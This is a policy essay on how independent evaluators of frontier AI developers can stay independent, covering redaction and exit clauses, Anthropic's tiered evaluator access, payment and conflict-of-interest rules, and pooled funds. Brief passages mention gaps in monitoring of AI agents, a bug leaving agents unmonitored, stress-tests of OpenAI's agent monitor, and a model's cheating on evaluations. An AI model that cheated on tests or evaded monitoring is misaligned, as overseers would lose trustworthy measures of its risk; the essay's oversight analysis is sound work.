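A bare statement that a review took place can do more harm than publishing nothing, because readers may take it as a sign that all is well. A summary is much better, and may be enough for a narrow test with a clear result. But people outside the company can challenge the evaluator's reasoning only if they can see it. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, and a published response from the developer stating which recommendations it will adopt.

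Even a detailed report needs some redactions. An evaluator may learn about a security weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed, or see a customer's private data. If developers couldn't keep such details out of the report, they would show evaluators less, and the investigation would be shallower even though the public could read all of its findings.

It is hard to allow redactions without letting the developer remove bad news. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting developers redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party, but not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is much vaguer than the other three grounds, which are fairly easy to apply. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property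 can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk.

For instance, an evaluator might find that a developer checks only one in 20 of its AI agents' actions because checking more would cost too much. That figure is the main finding, but a competitor could also learn something from it. The evaluator could publish that the company checks "a small minority" of actions, and say that it has withheld the exact figure and that the figure matters to its conclusion. Readers would then know roughly how serious the problem was. If the developer could remove the whole passage, readers wouldn't know about the problem at all.

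An exit clause is far more dangerous than a redaction right. In the form Charnock and colleagues describe, it would let the developer block the findings, though the evaluator would still disclose the purpose and dates of the work. This might persuade a nervous company to allow a first assessment. But if four of ten reviews were unfavourable and the developer blocked three of them, the public would see seven reports, only one of them unfavourable. The apparent rate of unfavourable results would fall from 40% to 14%. Readers could notice the three missing reports only if somebody kept count and treated each absence as a warning.

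The clause could also affect the reports that do appear. An evaluator that expects the developer to block a harsh report may reasonably decide that a mild one is better than none, so the developer could get softer wording without ever invoking the clause. Charnock and colleagues recognize that exit clauses may encourage companies to take part, but they want future agreements to guarantee that developers cannot block findings. That guarantee is worth having even if it means fewer assessments at first. An evaluator that does accept an exit clause should disclose it in every report it publishes under the agreement.

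Findings that are too sensitive to publish still need to reach someone who can act on them. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking them first to a senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. METR's public account of its first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, describes no formal process of this kind, although Anthropic acted quickly on some of the findings.

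### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not promise access.

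Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter from evaluators that asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed later that month, also included independent evaluation but did not specify how to carry it out.

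The companies took a harder line in private, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. They said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

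Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

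Reuters relied on anonymous sources, so the exact demands are uncertain. But Anthropic's reply confirms an important part of the story, because a company that has the right to approve newcomers' reports can also block them. OpenAI's reply is less conclusive, because a company that doesn't approve the full text can still remove most of the evidence if "confidential" has a broad enough meaning.

### Anthropic's three tiers

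A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. The company said it could not publish all of its safety information because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It wanted outsiders to examine that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It was developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described as follows.

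| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than METR's terms at OpenAI in the summer, because Anthropic risks a public complaint if it uses redactions to hide bad news.

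The reports differ on what METR can see. Reuters listed customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. CNA's shorter report listed customer data, privileged information and "certain" architecture details as subjects for redaction, which suggests that METR might see some of the architecture. Architecture could matter to a safety assessment if, for example, it affected how much of a model's reasoning people could read. METR could settle the question by listing in its first report what it asked for and did not get.

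SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, has much weaker publication rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Caution is understandable, since a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon, but a narrow redaction right would deal with that danger. Approval over the whole text also lets the company block criticism that poses no such danger.

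Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. Extending trust gradually to a new partner is normal, and SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report. But Anthropic will make this decision just after reading what SecureBio has written about it, which gives SecureBio a reason to be gentle even if nobody at Anthropic wants it to be. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria for the decision, such as careful handling of secrets and factual accuracy, before it sees the review.

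News coverage can blur this difference between tiers. In the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) wrote that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. That is fair for METR's six evaluators but would be wrong for SecureBio. Readers of a report by an outside evaluator at Anthropic therefore need to know which tier the evaluator was in when it wrote the report.

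METR does not appear to receive a fee. According to METR's *Featured Research*, its policy of taking no money from developers covers this kind of work, though the page doesn't mention the October arrangement by name. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test better than a paid contractor would. Any embedded team has more difficulty meeting the operational test, because the team works on the company's computers and can see only what the company's systems allow.

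METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. In its late November list of updates, METR did not attribute either review to the embedded team. It is therefore too early to know how Anthropic will use its redaction right when an evaluator with employee-like access finds something embarrassing.

### Accenture's evaluation practice

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes the partnership as creating "a full-service evaluation practice". Faculty's work would include evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and checking whether they behave as intended.

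This is a commercial arrangement, unlike METR's. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites Anthropic's announcement of the partnership as an example of evaluation that a company commissions and pays for, though it gives no amount. A large consulting firm can hire quickly in a field with few qualified people, and its survival is unlikely to depend on one contract. But it might hope for other business from Anthropic, so disclosing its evaluation fee alone would not reveal how much it had to lose.

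In October, when Reuters reported on the publication disputes, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told the news agency that independence and transparency were critical, but Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report their findings. Anthropic later said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Readers can therefore learn from Faculty's title of "embedded evaluator" where its staff work, but little about whether they can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes.

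### What OpenAI has done on its pledge

OpenAI has also given evaluators access, but for fixed periods. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR's list of updates does not link this work to Altman's promise, so it may have been separate. OpenAI's later projects with Transluce and Apollo Research are more clearly part of a programme, since OpenAI called them the first phase of its embedded assessments.

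As of November, OpenAI had started to keep its promise of employee-like access. But some projects were as short as Transluce's six weeks, so OpenAI had not matched the ongoing presence that Amodei promised at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues attribute a commitment to ongoing presence only to Amodei.

### More evidence and more familiarity

The best argument for working inside a company is that evaluators can compare what its staff write with what they do. They can ask the people who built a safety system how it works, and ask follow-up questions the same afternoon. METR and Redwood, working at OpenAI, were able to clarify how the company had put together the datasets they were analysing. Three people spent six days on that investigation, or at most 18 person-days. METR's six people at Anthropic could put in as much time in three days if they worked there full time.

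Embedding evaluators can also improve security, which makes developers more willing to show them sensitive material. An evaluator who reads a sensitive document on a company laptop in a company office doesn't need a copy that could be stolen.

Charnock and colleagues point to precedents in other industries. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. But these inspectors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them for writing a report it dislikes. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Legally required audits would change this, but METR's arrangement with Anthropic is voluntary.

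SE Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit, and SE Gyges believes METR might have to withdraw if it followed the same standard.

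SE Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. This is right about power, because METR can criticise a decision but cannot reverse it, but it understates METR's ability to report bad news. METR said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported an important safety claim, which an evaluator too friendly to criticise would be unlikely to do. However, that review came before the embedding, and months in the same office could make criticism harder.

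Familiarity with a company can bias evaluators even if they have no wish to please it. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's engineers learn why each shortcut seemed reasonable at the time, and may start to describe a weakness as an understandable trade-off. They may also adopt the company's terms and stop noticing the assumptions behind them. A reader might suspect this if an evaluator explains the company's reasons at length but says little about what could go wrong. In addition to rotation and cooling-off periods, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers from outside the company review the findings periodically. This seems practical for METR, which has staff elsewhere. An outside coworker could ask why a finding became milder between two drafts, and METR could publish the answer.

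*Key Institutional Considerations* makes the wider objection that embedding evaluators may make evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal. Insiders will naturally focus on the models and safeguards in front of them, and may neglect what happens when schools, hospitals or employers use the product. More access to Anthropic doesn't solve that problem, so other evaluators will still need to study the product in use.

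The proposal to stop embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once would make leaks less likely, but an evaluator confined to one company would lose the comparisons that METR could make across four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, and would depend on a single developer for all its inside access. The restriction would do less harm if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations. METR could then keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, while staff outside both teams compared the findings that each was free to publish.

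## Rules that protect evaluators who depend on a developer

An evaluator that takes a developer's money, or can't work without the access it provides, can still use firewalls, which are rules or structures that limit how far that dependence affects the evaluator's judgement. Firewalls can control how the developer pays, who may work on an evaluation, or what the evaluator must decide before testing. A rule in the evaluator's own policy is easier to adopt than a contract term that binds both sides, but the evaluator can also drop it.

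### Who has proposed firewalls

Evaluators wrote some of the proposals. In December 2025 Conrad Stosz and colleagues published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations, through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers. Its signatories want no frontier developer to own or govern such an evaluator, or to have other significant business with it. They also want evaluators to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

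Stosz chairs the group and is head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Transluce founded the group, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and people from METR and SecureBio also helped write AEF-1. These organisations would have to follow the rules, but they could also gain work if developers adopted AEF-1. They have an interest in a definition of independence that their own funding and staffing already satisfy.

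Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the group's members are too close to the AI industry and to the charities that fund AI safety. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", but his complaints about gaps in AEF-1 don't depend on that opinion.

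*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, calls for standard contracts so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage, the lead author, has a stake in this. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he introduces the non-profit he co-founded to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal".

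Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, suggest rotation, cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. They also endorse the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on payment and other business. In their acknowledgements, they thank staff at Apollo Research and METR, which both do this kind of evaluation. The agreement between these proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Four of the eight people who wrote the GovAI paper had also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as had at least four of those who wrote AEF-1.

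The developers' position is much less specific. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed "independence of judgment" among the features of an effective assessment and asked for "sustainable funding models", but it set no rule on payments, shares or jobs. Its four basic principles were rigour, expertise, appropriate access and security. It also allowed a developer's own staff to do some open-ended assessments if they were sufficiently independent of the teams doing the main tests. The Forum was describing its members' practices and did not claim to set a standard. However, strict rules would limit its members' choice of evaluators.

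### How the developer pays

The crudest threat is that an evaluator earns more for a favourable report. Banning payment that depends on the findings removes this threat with almost no downside. The contract could include this clause: "The developer will pay half the fee on the first day of testing and half when the evaluator delivers its report, whatever the report concludes." *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* likewise recommends paying evaluators for reaching milestones. The ban should also cover credits, shares, discounts and promises of future work, because the developer could otherwise use them to reward a favourable report.

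A strict ban on outcome-contingent pay would also rule out bounties, which reward bad news by paying a tester for each weakness found. Bounties are a good way to find flaws, but someone who earns $10,000 per flaw shouldn't also write the overall judgement of whether the model is safe. The clearest sign that the ban has failed is a payment due when the developer "accepts" or "approves" the report. Another is a bonus added by amendment after the developer has seen a draft.

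Payment in advance prevents a developer from delaying or withholding the fee because it dislikes a draft. The developer can pay the whole amount before testing or deposit it with a third party, which releases it on delivery. This gives the developer less bargaining power if the work is late or careless, so the contract should allow a refund for work the evaluator never delivered, but not for conclusions the developer disputes. Unpaid invoices during the review of a draft would be a warning sign. Prepayment doesn't stop a developer from denying the evaluator its next contract, as the rating agencies' experience showed.

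An evaluator that takes no fee needs similar protection for its access. Charnock and colleagues want both sides to agree access rights before a review begins, which would make it harder for the developer to cut off access after an unwelcome finding. For example, the contract could guarantee access for a year and allow the developer to end it early only for a security breach. Bak-Coleman points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. A longer guarantee would only postpone that problem.

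A cap on income from one developer limits how much an evaluator would lose if that developer stopped paying it. Failure First's *AI Safety Lab Independence Criteria* proposes that no single source should supply more than 30% of an organisation's operating revenue. Failure First has far less standing in the field than the other groups, but its number is useful because the others are vague about the limit. The cap also applies to donors, so an organisation with one dominant donor, as Epoch AI appears to have, would probably exceed it even if it took no money from developers.

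Caps on the share of income an evaluator can get from one developer are hard for small and new evaluators to meet, because their first contract may be most of their income. Caps also need a definition of income that includes free computing credits. Otherwise a developer could cut its fee by $500,000, provide $500,000 of credits instead, and leave the evaluator just as dependent. An evaluator's accounts would show a breach only if it publishes each developer's share. If that share is just below the limit every year while free credits grow, the evaluator is probably avoiding the cap.

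### Advice and other business

An evaluator that sells advice to a developer may end up judging its own work. Suppose it helps design a system for monitoring AI agents and tests that system a few months later. If the agents evade the monitoring, the evaluator has to report that its own advice was poor. Advisory work may also bring in more money than the evaluation, which gives the evaluator another reason to keep the client happy.

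Accounting has the best-known rule against such conflicts of interest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed by the US Congress in 2002 after Enron collapsed, bars a firm that audits a public company from also selling it certain services, including bookkeeping, valuations, legal work and the design of financial computer systems. For most other services, such as tax advice, the firm needs advance approval from the company's audit committee, which is made up of independent directors. The company still pays its auditor, but the act makes this committee responsible for hiring the firm and setting its pay, so the managers whose figures are being audited don't make those decisions. An AI developer could copy this by letting independent board members hire its evaluators.

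The AI Evaluator Forum's condition covers any "significant" commercial business, so a contract based on it should give a figure for what counts as significant. The letter came out on 18 September 2026, the same day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Accenture would have to count all the group's business with Anthropic, including work by people who have no contact with the evaluation team.

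Specialist evaluators that offer products can face the same question. The website that carries Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also promotes a monitoring product called Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. There is no sign that either product has compromised an evaluation. But if a developer became a large customer, the evaluator would have a commercial relationship to protect even if it evaluated for free.

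A ban on advice shouldn't stop an evaluator from telling a developer what it finds. During its first embedded assessment at Anthropic, METR discovered a bug that left some of the company's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. The rule should allow an evaluator to report a fault as part of the evaluation, but not to accept a separate fee for designing the repair. This means developers may lose useful help, because the people who are best at breaking a safeguard may also be the best at improving it. If an evaluator's report praises a system designed by another team at its own firm, that would suggest the rule isn't working.

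### Shares, former jobs and job offers

An evaluator's employees who own shares in a developer may lose money if they report something alarming about it. A recusal rule bars them from testing the company, writing about it or reviewing colleagues' work on it. The rule should also cover options and close relatives' holdings, as well as shares in rival developers, which give employees a reason to be harsh.

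Evaluators could copy a procedure that audit firms already follow. Charnock and colleagues cite an American rule that requires an audit firm to describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably affect its independence, both before accepting a client and every year afterwards. The firm must also confirm in writing that it is independent.

Recusal deprives an evaluation of expertise when the people with shares in the developer are former employees who know its systems well. They could sell, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. The rule has failed if a supposedly recused employee comments on a draft or appears in meeting notes.

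Job offers can create a much larger conflict than shares. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator, Andy, who co-founds a developer with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the developer, and his charity funds Andy's organisation. While Andy is evaluating the developer, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman uses this example to argue that AEF-1 gives too little weight to family ties, donors' investments and pending job offers.

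A job offer from a developer can give a tester a much larger financial incentive than shares in the company. Suppose a tester earns $200,000 and owns $300,000 of shares in the developer. If a bad report reduced the company's value by 1%, the tester would lose $3,000. A job there at four times the salary would pay an extra $600,000 in the first year alone. Evaluators should therefore ask staff about job offers as well as shares. They should require staff to disclose any job approach from a frontier developer within a few days, and to stop work on that company until they have turned the offer down.

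A cooling-off period goes further by making evaluators wait before joining a developer they have evaluated. Charnock and colleagues would extend the restriction to the developer's competitors. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people who leave a developer to become evaluators, since they might otherwise have to judge a system they built. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs and past consulting.

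Writing this restriction into an employment contract may not work in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state generally won't enforce a contract that stops someone from taking a new job. Sarbanes-Oxley restricts the audit firm instead. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked for the firm on the company's audit during the previous year.

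Copying that rule for AI could backfire. If hiring one of METR's testers disqualified METR for a year, a developer could get rid of its harshest evaluator with one generous job offer. A safer rule would disqualify the evaluator only from work the departing employee led, and require someone else to recheck that employee's recent conclusions.

Any waiting period before testers can join a company they evaluated makes recruitment harder for evaluators, which already pay less than developers. Evaluators might have to pay departing staff while they wait. If testers regularly join companies they have just evaluated, the evaluator either has no cooling-off rule or isn't enforcing it.

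Rotation rules are meant to keep reviewers from becoming too familiar with the company they review. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over after five years, though the firm can keep the client. That is far too long for AI, where an evaluator might test a dozen models from one company in five years. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating between successive reviews, but Anthropic released at least three sets of models between September and November 2026. A new team for each set would have spent much of its time learning how the company's systems work.

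Replacing half the team every six months would keep some of that knowledge, but it would still require enough qualified people for two teams, which many evaluators don't have. Rotation also fails if the same person keeps drafting the conclusions under a new job title.

### Plans made in advance and reviews afterwards

Evaluators can also protect themselves by deciding how they will judge a model before they see its results. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it counted cheating. METR published all of them, but an evaluator that wanted to please a client could have reported only the lowest. A dated plan that specified how to count cheating would have made this easy to spot.

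*Key Institutional Considerations* recommends basing the whole engagement, including access and payment, on a pre-evaluation plan. The plan should state the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the result that would count as dangerous. It could also set the wording for borderline results, such as three successes in 20 attempts, so that the evaluator couldn't choose a milder description afterwards.

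Apollo Research proposes designing embedded evaluations to test a developer's safety claims. A developer that has to state its claim first will find it harder to replace it with a weaker one later. But evaluators should also choose some questions themselves, to cover risks the developer leaves out.

A rigid plan can stop evaluators from following up on a surprise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria and to change the scope when a new issue emerges. An evaluator with a plan can still do both if it labels and explains every later change. It should also withhold detailed tasks from the developer, which could otherwise train its model on them, and leave a copy of the plan with an outsider. An unexplained difference between the plan and the report is the sign that this safeguard has failed.

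Outside review is useful for judgements that no plan can settle, such as how worried to sound. The reviewer needs to see the evidence and early drafts to notice any softening. Staff from elsewhere in the evaluator's organisation can do this quickly and already understand the methods. But their salaries may depend on the same client, so their review protects better against familiarity than against financial pressure.

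A reviewer from another organisation doesn't have that problem, though the developer then has to trust more people with its secrets. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to invite several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. Reviewers who never change a conclusion may be checking good work. The evaluator could test whether they catch mistakes by occasionally giving them a draft with a deliberate error.

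### What evaluators' own policies cover

Evaluators differ more in the kinds of support they accept than in whether they accept any.

| Evaluator | Known terms | Where it most needs a firewall |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses AI companies' money and gifts from frontier companies' staff; uses free tokens | Guaranteed access, including tokens |
| Apollo Research | Believes evaluators should receive fair pay | Fixed fees, an income cap and limits on product sales |
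| Transluce | Takes no fee for its OpenAI project; OpenAI covers computing | A computing budget agreed before testing |
| SecureBio | Anthropic must approve its current review and will then consider giving it more access | Criteria for that decision, set in advance |
| Epoch AI | Names its developer clients; invests in AI and semiconductor stocks | Income from each client, and rules on its investments |
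| Gray Swan | Does private evaluations for labs; pays for its public tracker | Separate staff for clients and the tracker |

METR has the strictest known rule on money, which is in effect to take none from developers. Its staff can still have friends at developers or hope to work there, so it needs the rules on recusal and cooling-off as much as a paid evaluator does. Apollo Research's position requires more financial safeguards, but a fair fee at least lets an evaluator finish its tests without depending on a donor. Irregular and Gray Swan, both AI security companies, have to manage the same conflict when they evaluate their own customers' models.

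Few organisations could copy METR's refusal of developer money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as "unpredictable and insufficient". METR's recent fundraising shows that a famous evaluator can raise a lot from donations, but grant income can swing sharply from year to year, as Redwood Research's did. An evaluator with no reserves might have to close after a bad year or accept whatever terms a developer offered.

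### An evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one developer

A hypothetical evaluator has 16 employees and an income of $4 million. Developer A pays $1.6 million of this, $1.2 million for evaluations and $400,000 for advice on monitoring, and the rest comes from donors and smaller clients. Six employees know enough about hacking to run the main tests. One of them owns shares in Developer A, another left Developer A eight months ago, and the team's leader has run the last three evaluations for Developer A.

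| Rule | What breaks it | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome-contingent payment | Developer A owes the last $300,000 only when it "accepts" the report | It pays on delivery, or in advance |
| No sale of advice | $400,000 of advisory work | The evaluator gives up that work |
| 20% income cap | Developer A supplies 40% of income, or 33% without the advice | It can pay at most $600,000 |
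| Recusal of shareholders | One tester's shares | The tester sells them or stays out |
| One-year cooling-off | One tester's recent job | The tester waits four more months |
| Rotation after three evaluations | The leader's record | Someone else takes over |

The first change costs nothing, but the cap is severe. With $2.4 million from other sources, the evaluator can take at most $600,000 from Developer A, which is 20% of the resulting $3 million total. This is less than $800,000, or 20% of the current $4 million, because the evaluator's total income falls as Developer A pays less. The evaluator loses $1 million, including payment for the advisory work, and if each employee costs $250,000, it has to cut four of its 16 jobs.

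Under a 20% cap, the evaluator would have to double its other income to $4.8 million to keep all $1.2 million of evaluation work. If its other income stayed the same, a 30% cap would allow Developer A to pay about $1.03 million. An evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least five clients under a 20% cap, which is a large share of all frontier developers.

Even after these cuts, the evaluator could lose $600,000 a year, and on the earlier assumptions about renewal and detection it would still gain by softening a report. The cap therefore can't replace outside review or a plan made in advance. Phasing in the cap, with limits of 40%, 30% and 20% over three years, would give the evaluator time to find other clients.

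The staffing rules would do more immediate damage. They exclude only three of 16 employees, but those three are half of the people who can run the tests. If the work takes 60 person-days, six testers need ten days and three need 20. If a developer allows only ten days before launch, three testers would finish half the work, and incomplete testing usually makes a model look safer. Strict rules against biased evaluators could therefore lead to a report that understates the risks as much as a biased evaluator's would.

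The evaluator may struggle to hire replacements. The Frontier Model Forum says people with both deep knowledge of AI and expertise in a field such as biosecurity or cybersecurity are rare. The Forum's members benefit from loose rules, but Charnock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think excluding everyone with a past connection to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable, and put more weight on disclosing and managing each conflict.

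In this case, the shareholder should not take part while still holding the shares, because they would profit directly from a mild report. The former employee could test systems they hadn't worked on, with a colleague checking the results. The outgoing leader could help the new leader during one evaluation, but not write or approve its conclusions. Five of the six experts could then take part, and the evaluator would name both exceptions in its report.

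## Pooled funds that separate paying from choosing

An income cap reduces an evaluator's dependence on one developer, but the evaluator may have to shrink to meet it. With a pooled fund, several developers pay in, and an administrator they do not control uses the money to hire evaluators. Evaluators can still rely on developers' money, but a developer can't shop for a lenient evaluator or punish a harsh one by withholding the next contract. The new audit system in Gujarat, which cut false pollution reports by about 80%, included a central pool of this kind.

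No such fund appears to exist yet for evaluating frontier models, but two have been proposed in detail. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a voluntary AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and two colleagues, proposed a compulsory fund in November 2026 that would pay licensed IVOs to evaluate AI systems, starting with those of frontier developers.

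### Who pays, and how much

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres). When they wrote, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The fee would rise as companies spent more, and charities could add to the fund.

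Capital spending is an awkward basis for the fee. A company that built $40 billion of data centres would owe $20 million, but one that rented the same computing power might owe very little, because rent often counts as a running cost. A fee on all computing costs would treat both companies alike.

Kalkar and colleagues would instead base the fee on the work each company creates for evaluators. The fee would depend on the company's model families, how much they change, what access a test needs and how complex the test is. Larger companies would pay more, on a sliding scale like the one clothing brands use to pay for factory safety under the International Accord. A developer could try to lower its fee by calling a new model a minor update, so the administrator should decide what counts as a material change.

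A law would require AI companies to pay into the fund in advance and would let the fund collect unpaid bills. Drug companies have paid fees for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but the agency still decides whether a drug is safe. Kalkar and colleagues think AI companies should pay because they create the risks, know the most about them and profit from the products.

A third plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), combines an opt-in industry fee with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies may resist an opt-in fee less than a mandatory one, but those that most need an outside evaluation could stay out.

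### Who runs the fund

Developers could still influence evaluators if they controlled the administrator. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar developers and evaluators from governing it. A designation body would license the evaluators. The administrator would operate under that body but have its own governors. It would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it. A publicly accountable institution would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

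Koivula and Tlaie ask for an independent non-profit that takes input from industry and civil society. They want the Frontier Model Forum to bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The Forum could probably do this quickly, but its members include the companies whose models the fund would test, so the fund would need a clear limit on those companies' input. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on what a job requires, but not vote on who gets it.

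Politicians could also capture the administrator. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced federal agencies' independence and expertise, and that partisan influence on the agencies has grown. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a designation body outside government might be better protected from political shifts and could avoid government salary caps.

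Evaluators would also come to depend on the administrator. An evaluator that got 90% of its income from the pool might hesitate to criticise the pool's rules or its choice of tests. It would help if the administrator published its reasons for each assignment and allowed appeals, and if evaluators earned some of their income elsewhere.

Competition law is another reason to keep developers at a distance from the fund. Koivula and Tlaie note that competitors who pool resources can raise antitrust concerns, and they expect an independent administrator to help. For example, the administrator would need to know when each model will be ready for testing, and companies that told each other their release dates could use them to coordinate launches. Each developer could instead give its dates to the administrator in confidence. The fund should also admit every developer on the same terms, so that the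 founders can't use it to shut out a newcomer.

### How evaluators qualify and get assignments

To qualify for the AI Assessment Fund, an evaluator would need a record of red teaming and strong security, and would have to use approved methods. Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing evaluators for particular kinds of work. A licence to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms, for instance, would not cover hacking tests. The designation body would inspect a sample of each evaluator's work and could withdraw licences.

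The fund also needs a definition of a conflict of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on ownership, other business and contingent payment are a reasonable minimum, but the fund needs a stricter rule about competitors. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. If the fund copied that rule, it could assign a developer's model to an evaluator that a competitor controls.

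Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would bid for a job by submitting a pre-evaluation plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would check each bidder's expertise, security and staffing, and compare prices only among qualified bidders. If several qualified, the committee would choose by rotation or competition. The developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not propose its own choice.

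The administrator would pay at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection. It would accept the work if certified people had done it according to the plan, so the developer couldn't delay payment by disputing the conclusions. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

Matching evaluators to jobs is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where the audit firms all took the same standard measurements. Thurnherr and colleagues note that even a simple set of questions may require deep knowledge of virology or misinformation. A lottery among all licensed evaluators could assign a virology test to cybersecurity specialists. The administrator could hold a separate lottery for each speciality, but some specialities would have very few evaluators. Many experts hold shares in frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding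 them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations work on an evaluation together if one of them took responsibility for it. An evaluator without conflicts of interest could then lead the work and write the conclusions, with technical advice from a specialist who owns shares in the developer. The report would need to disclose the specialist's shares and role.

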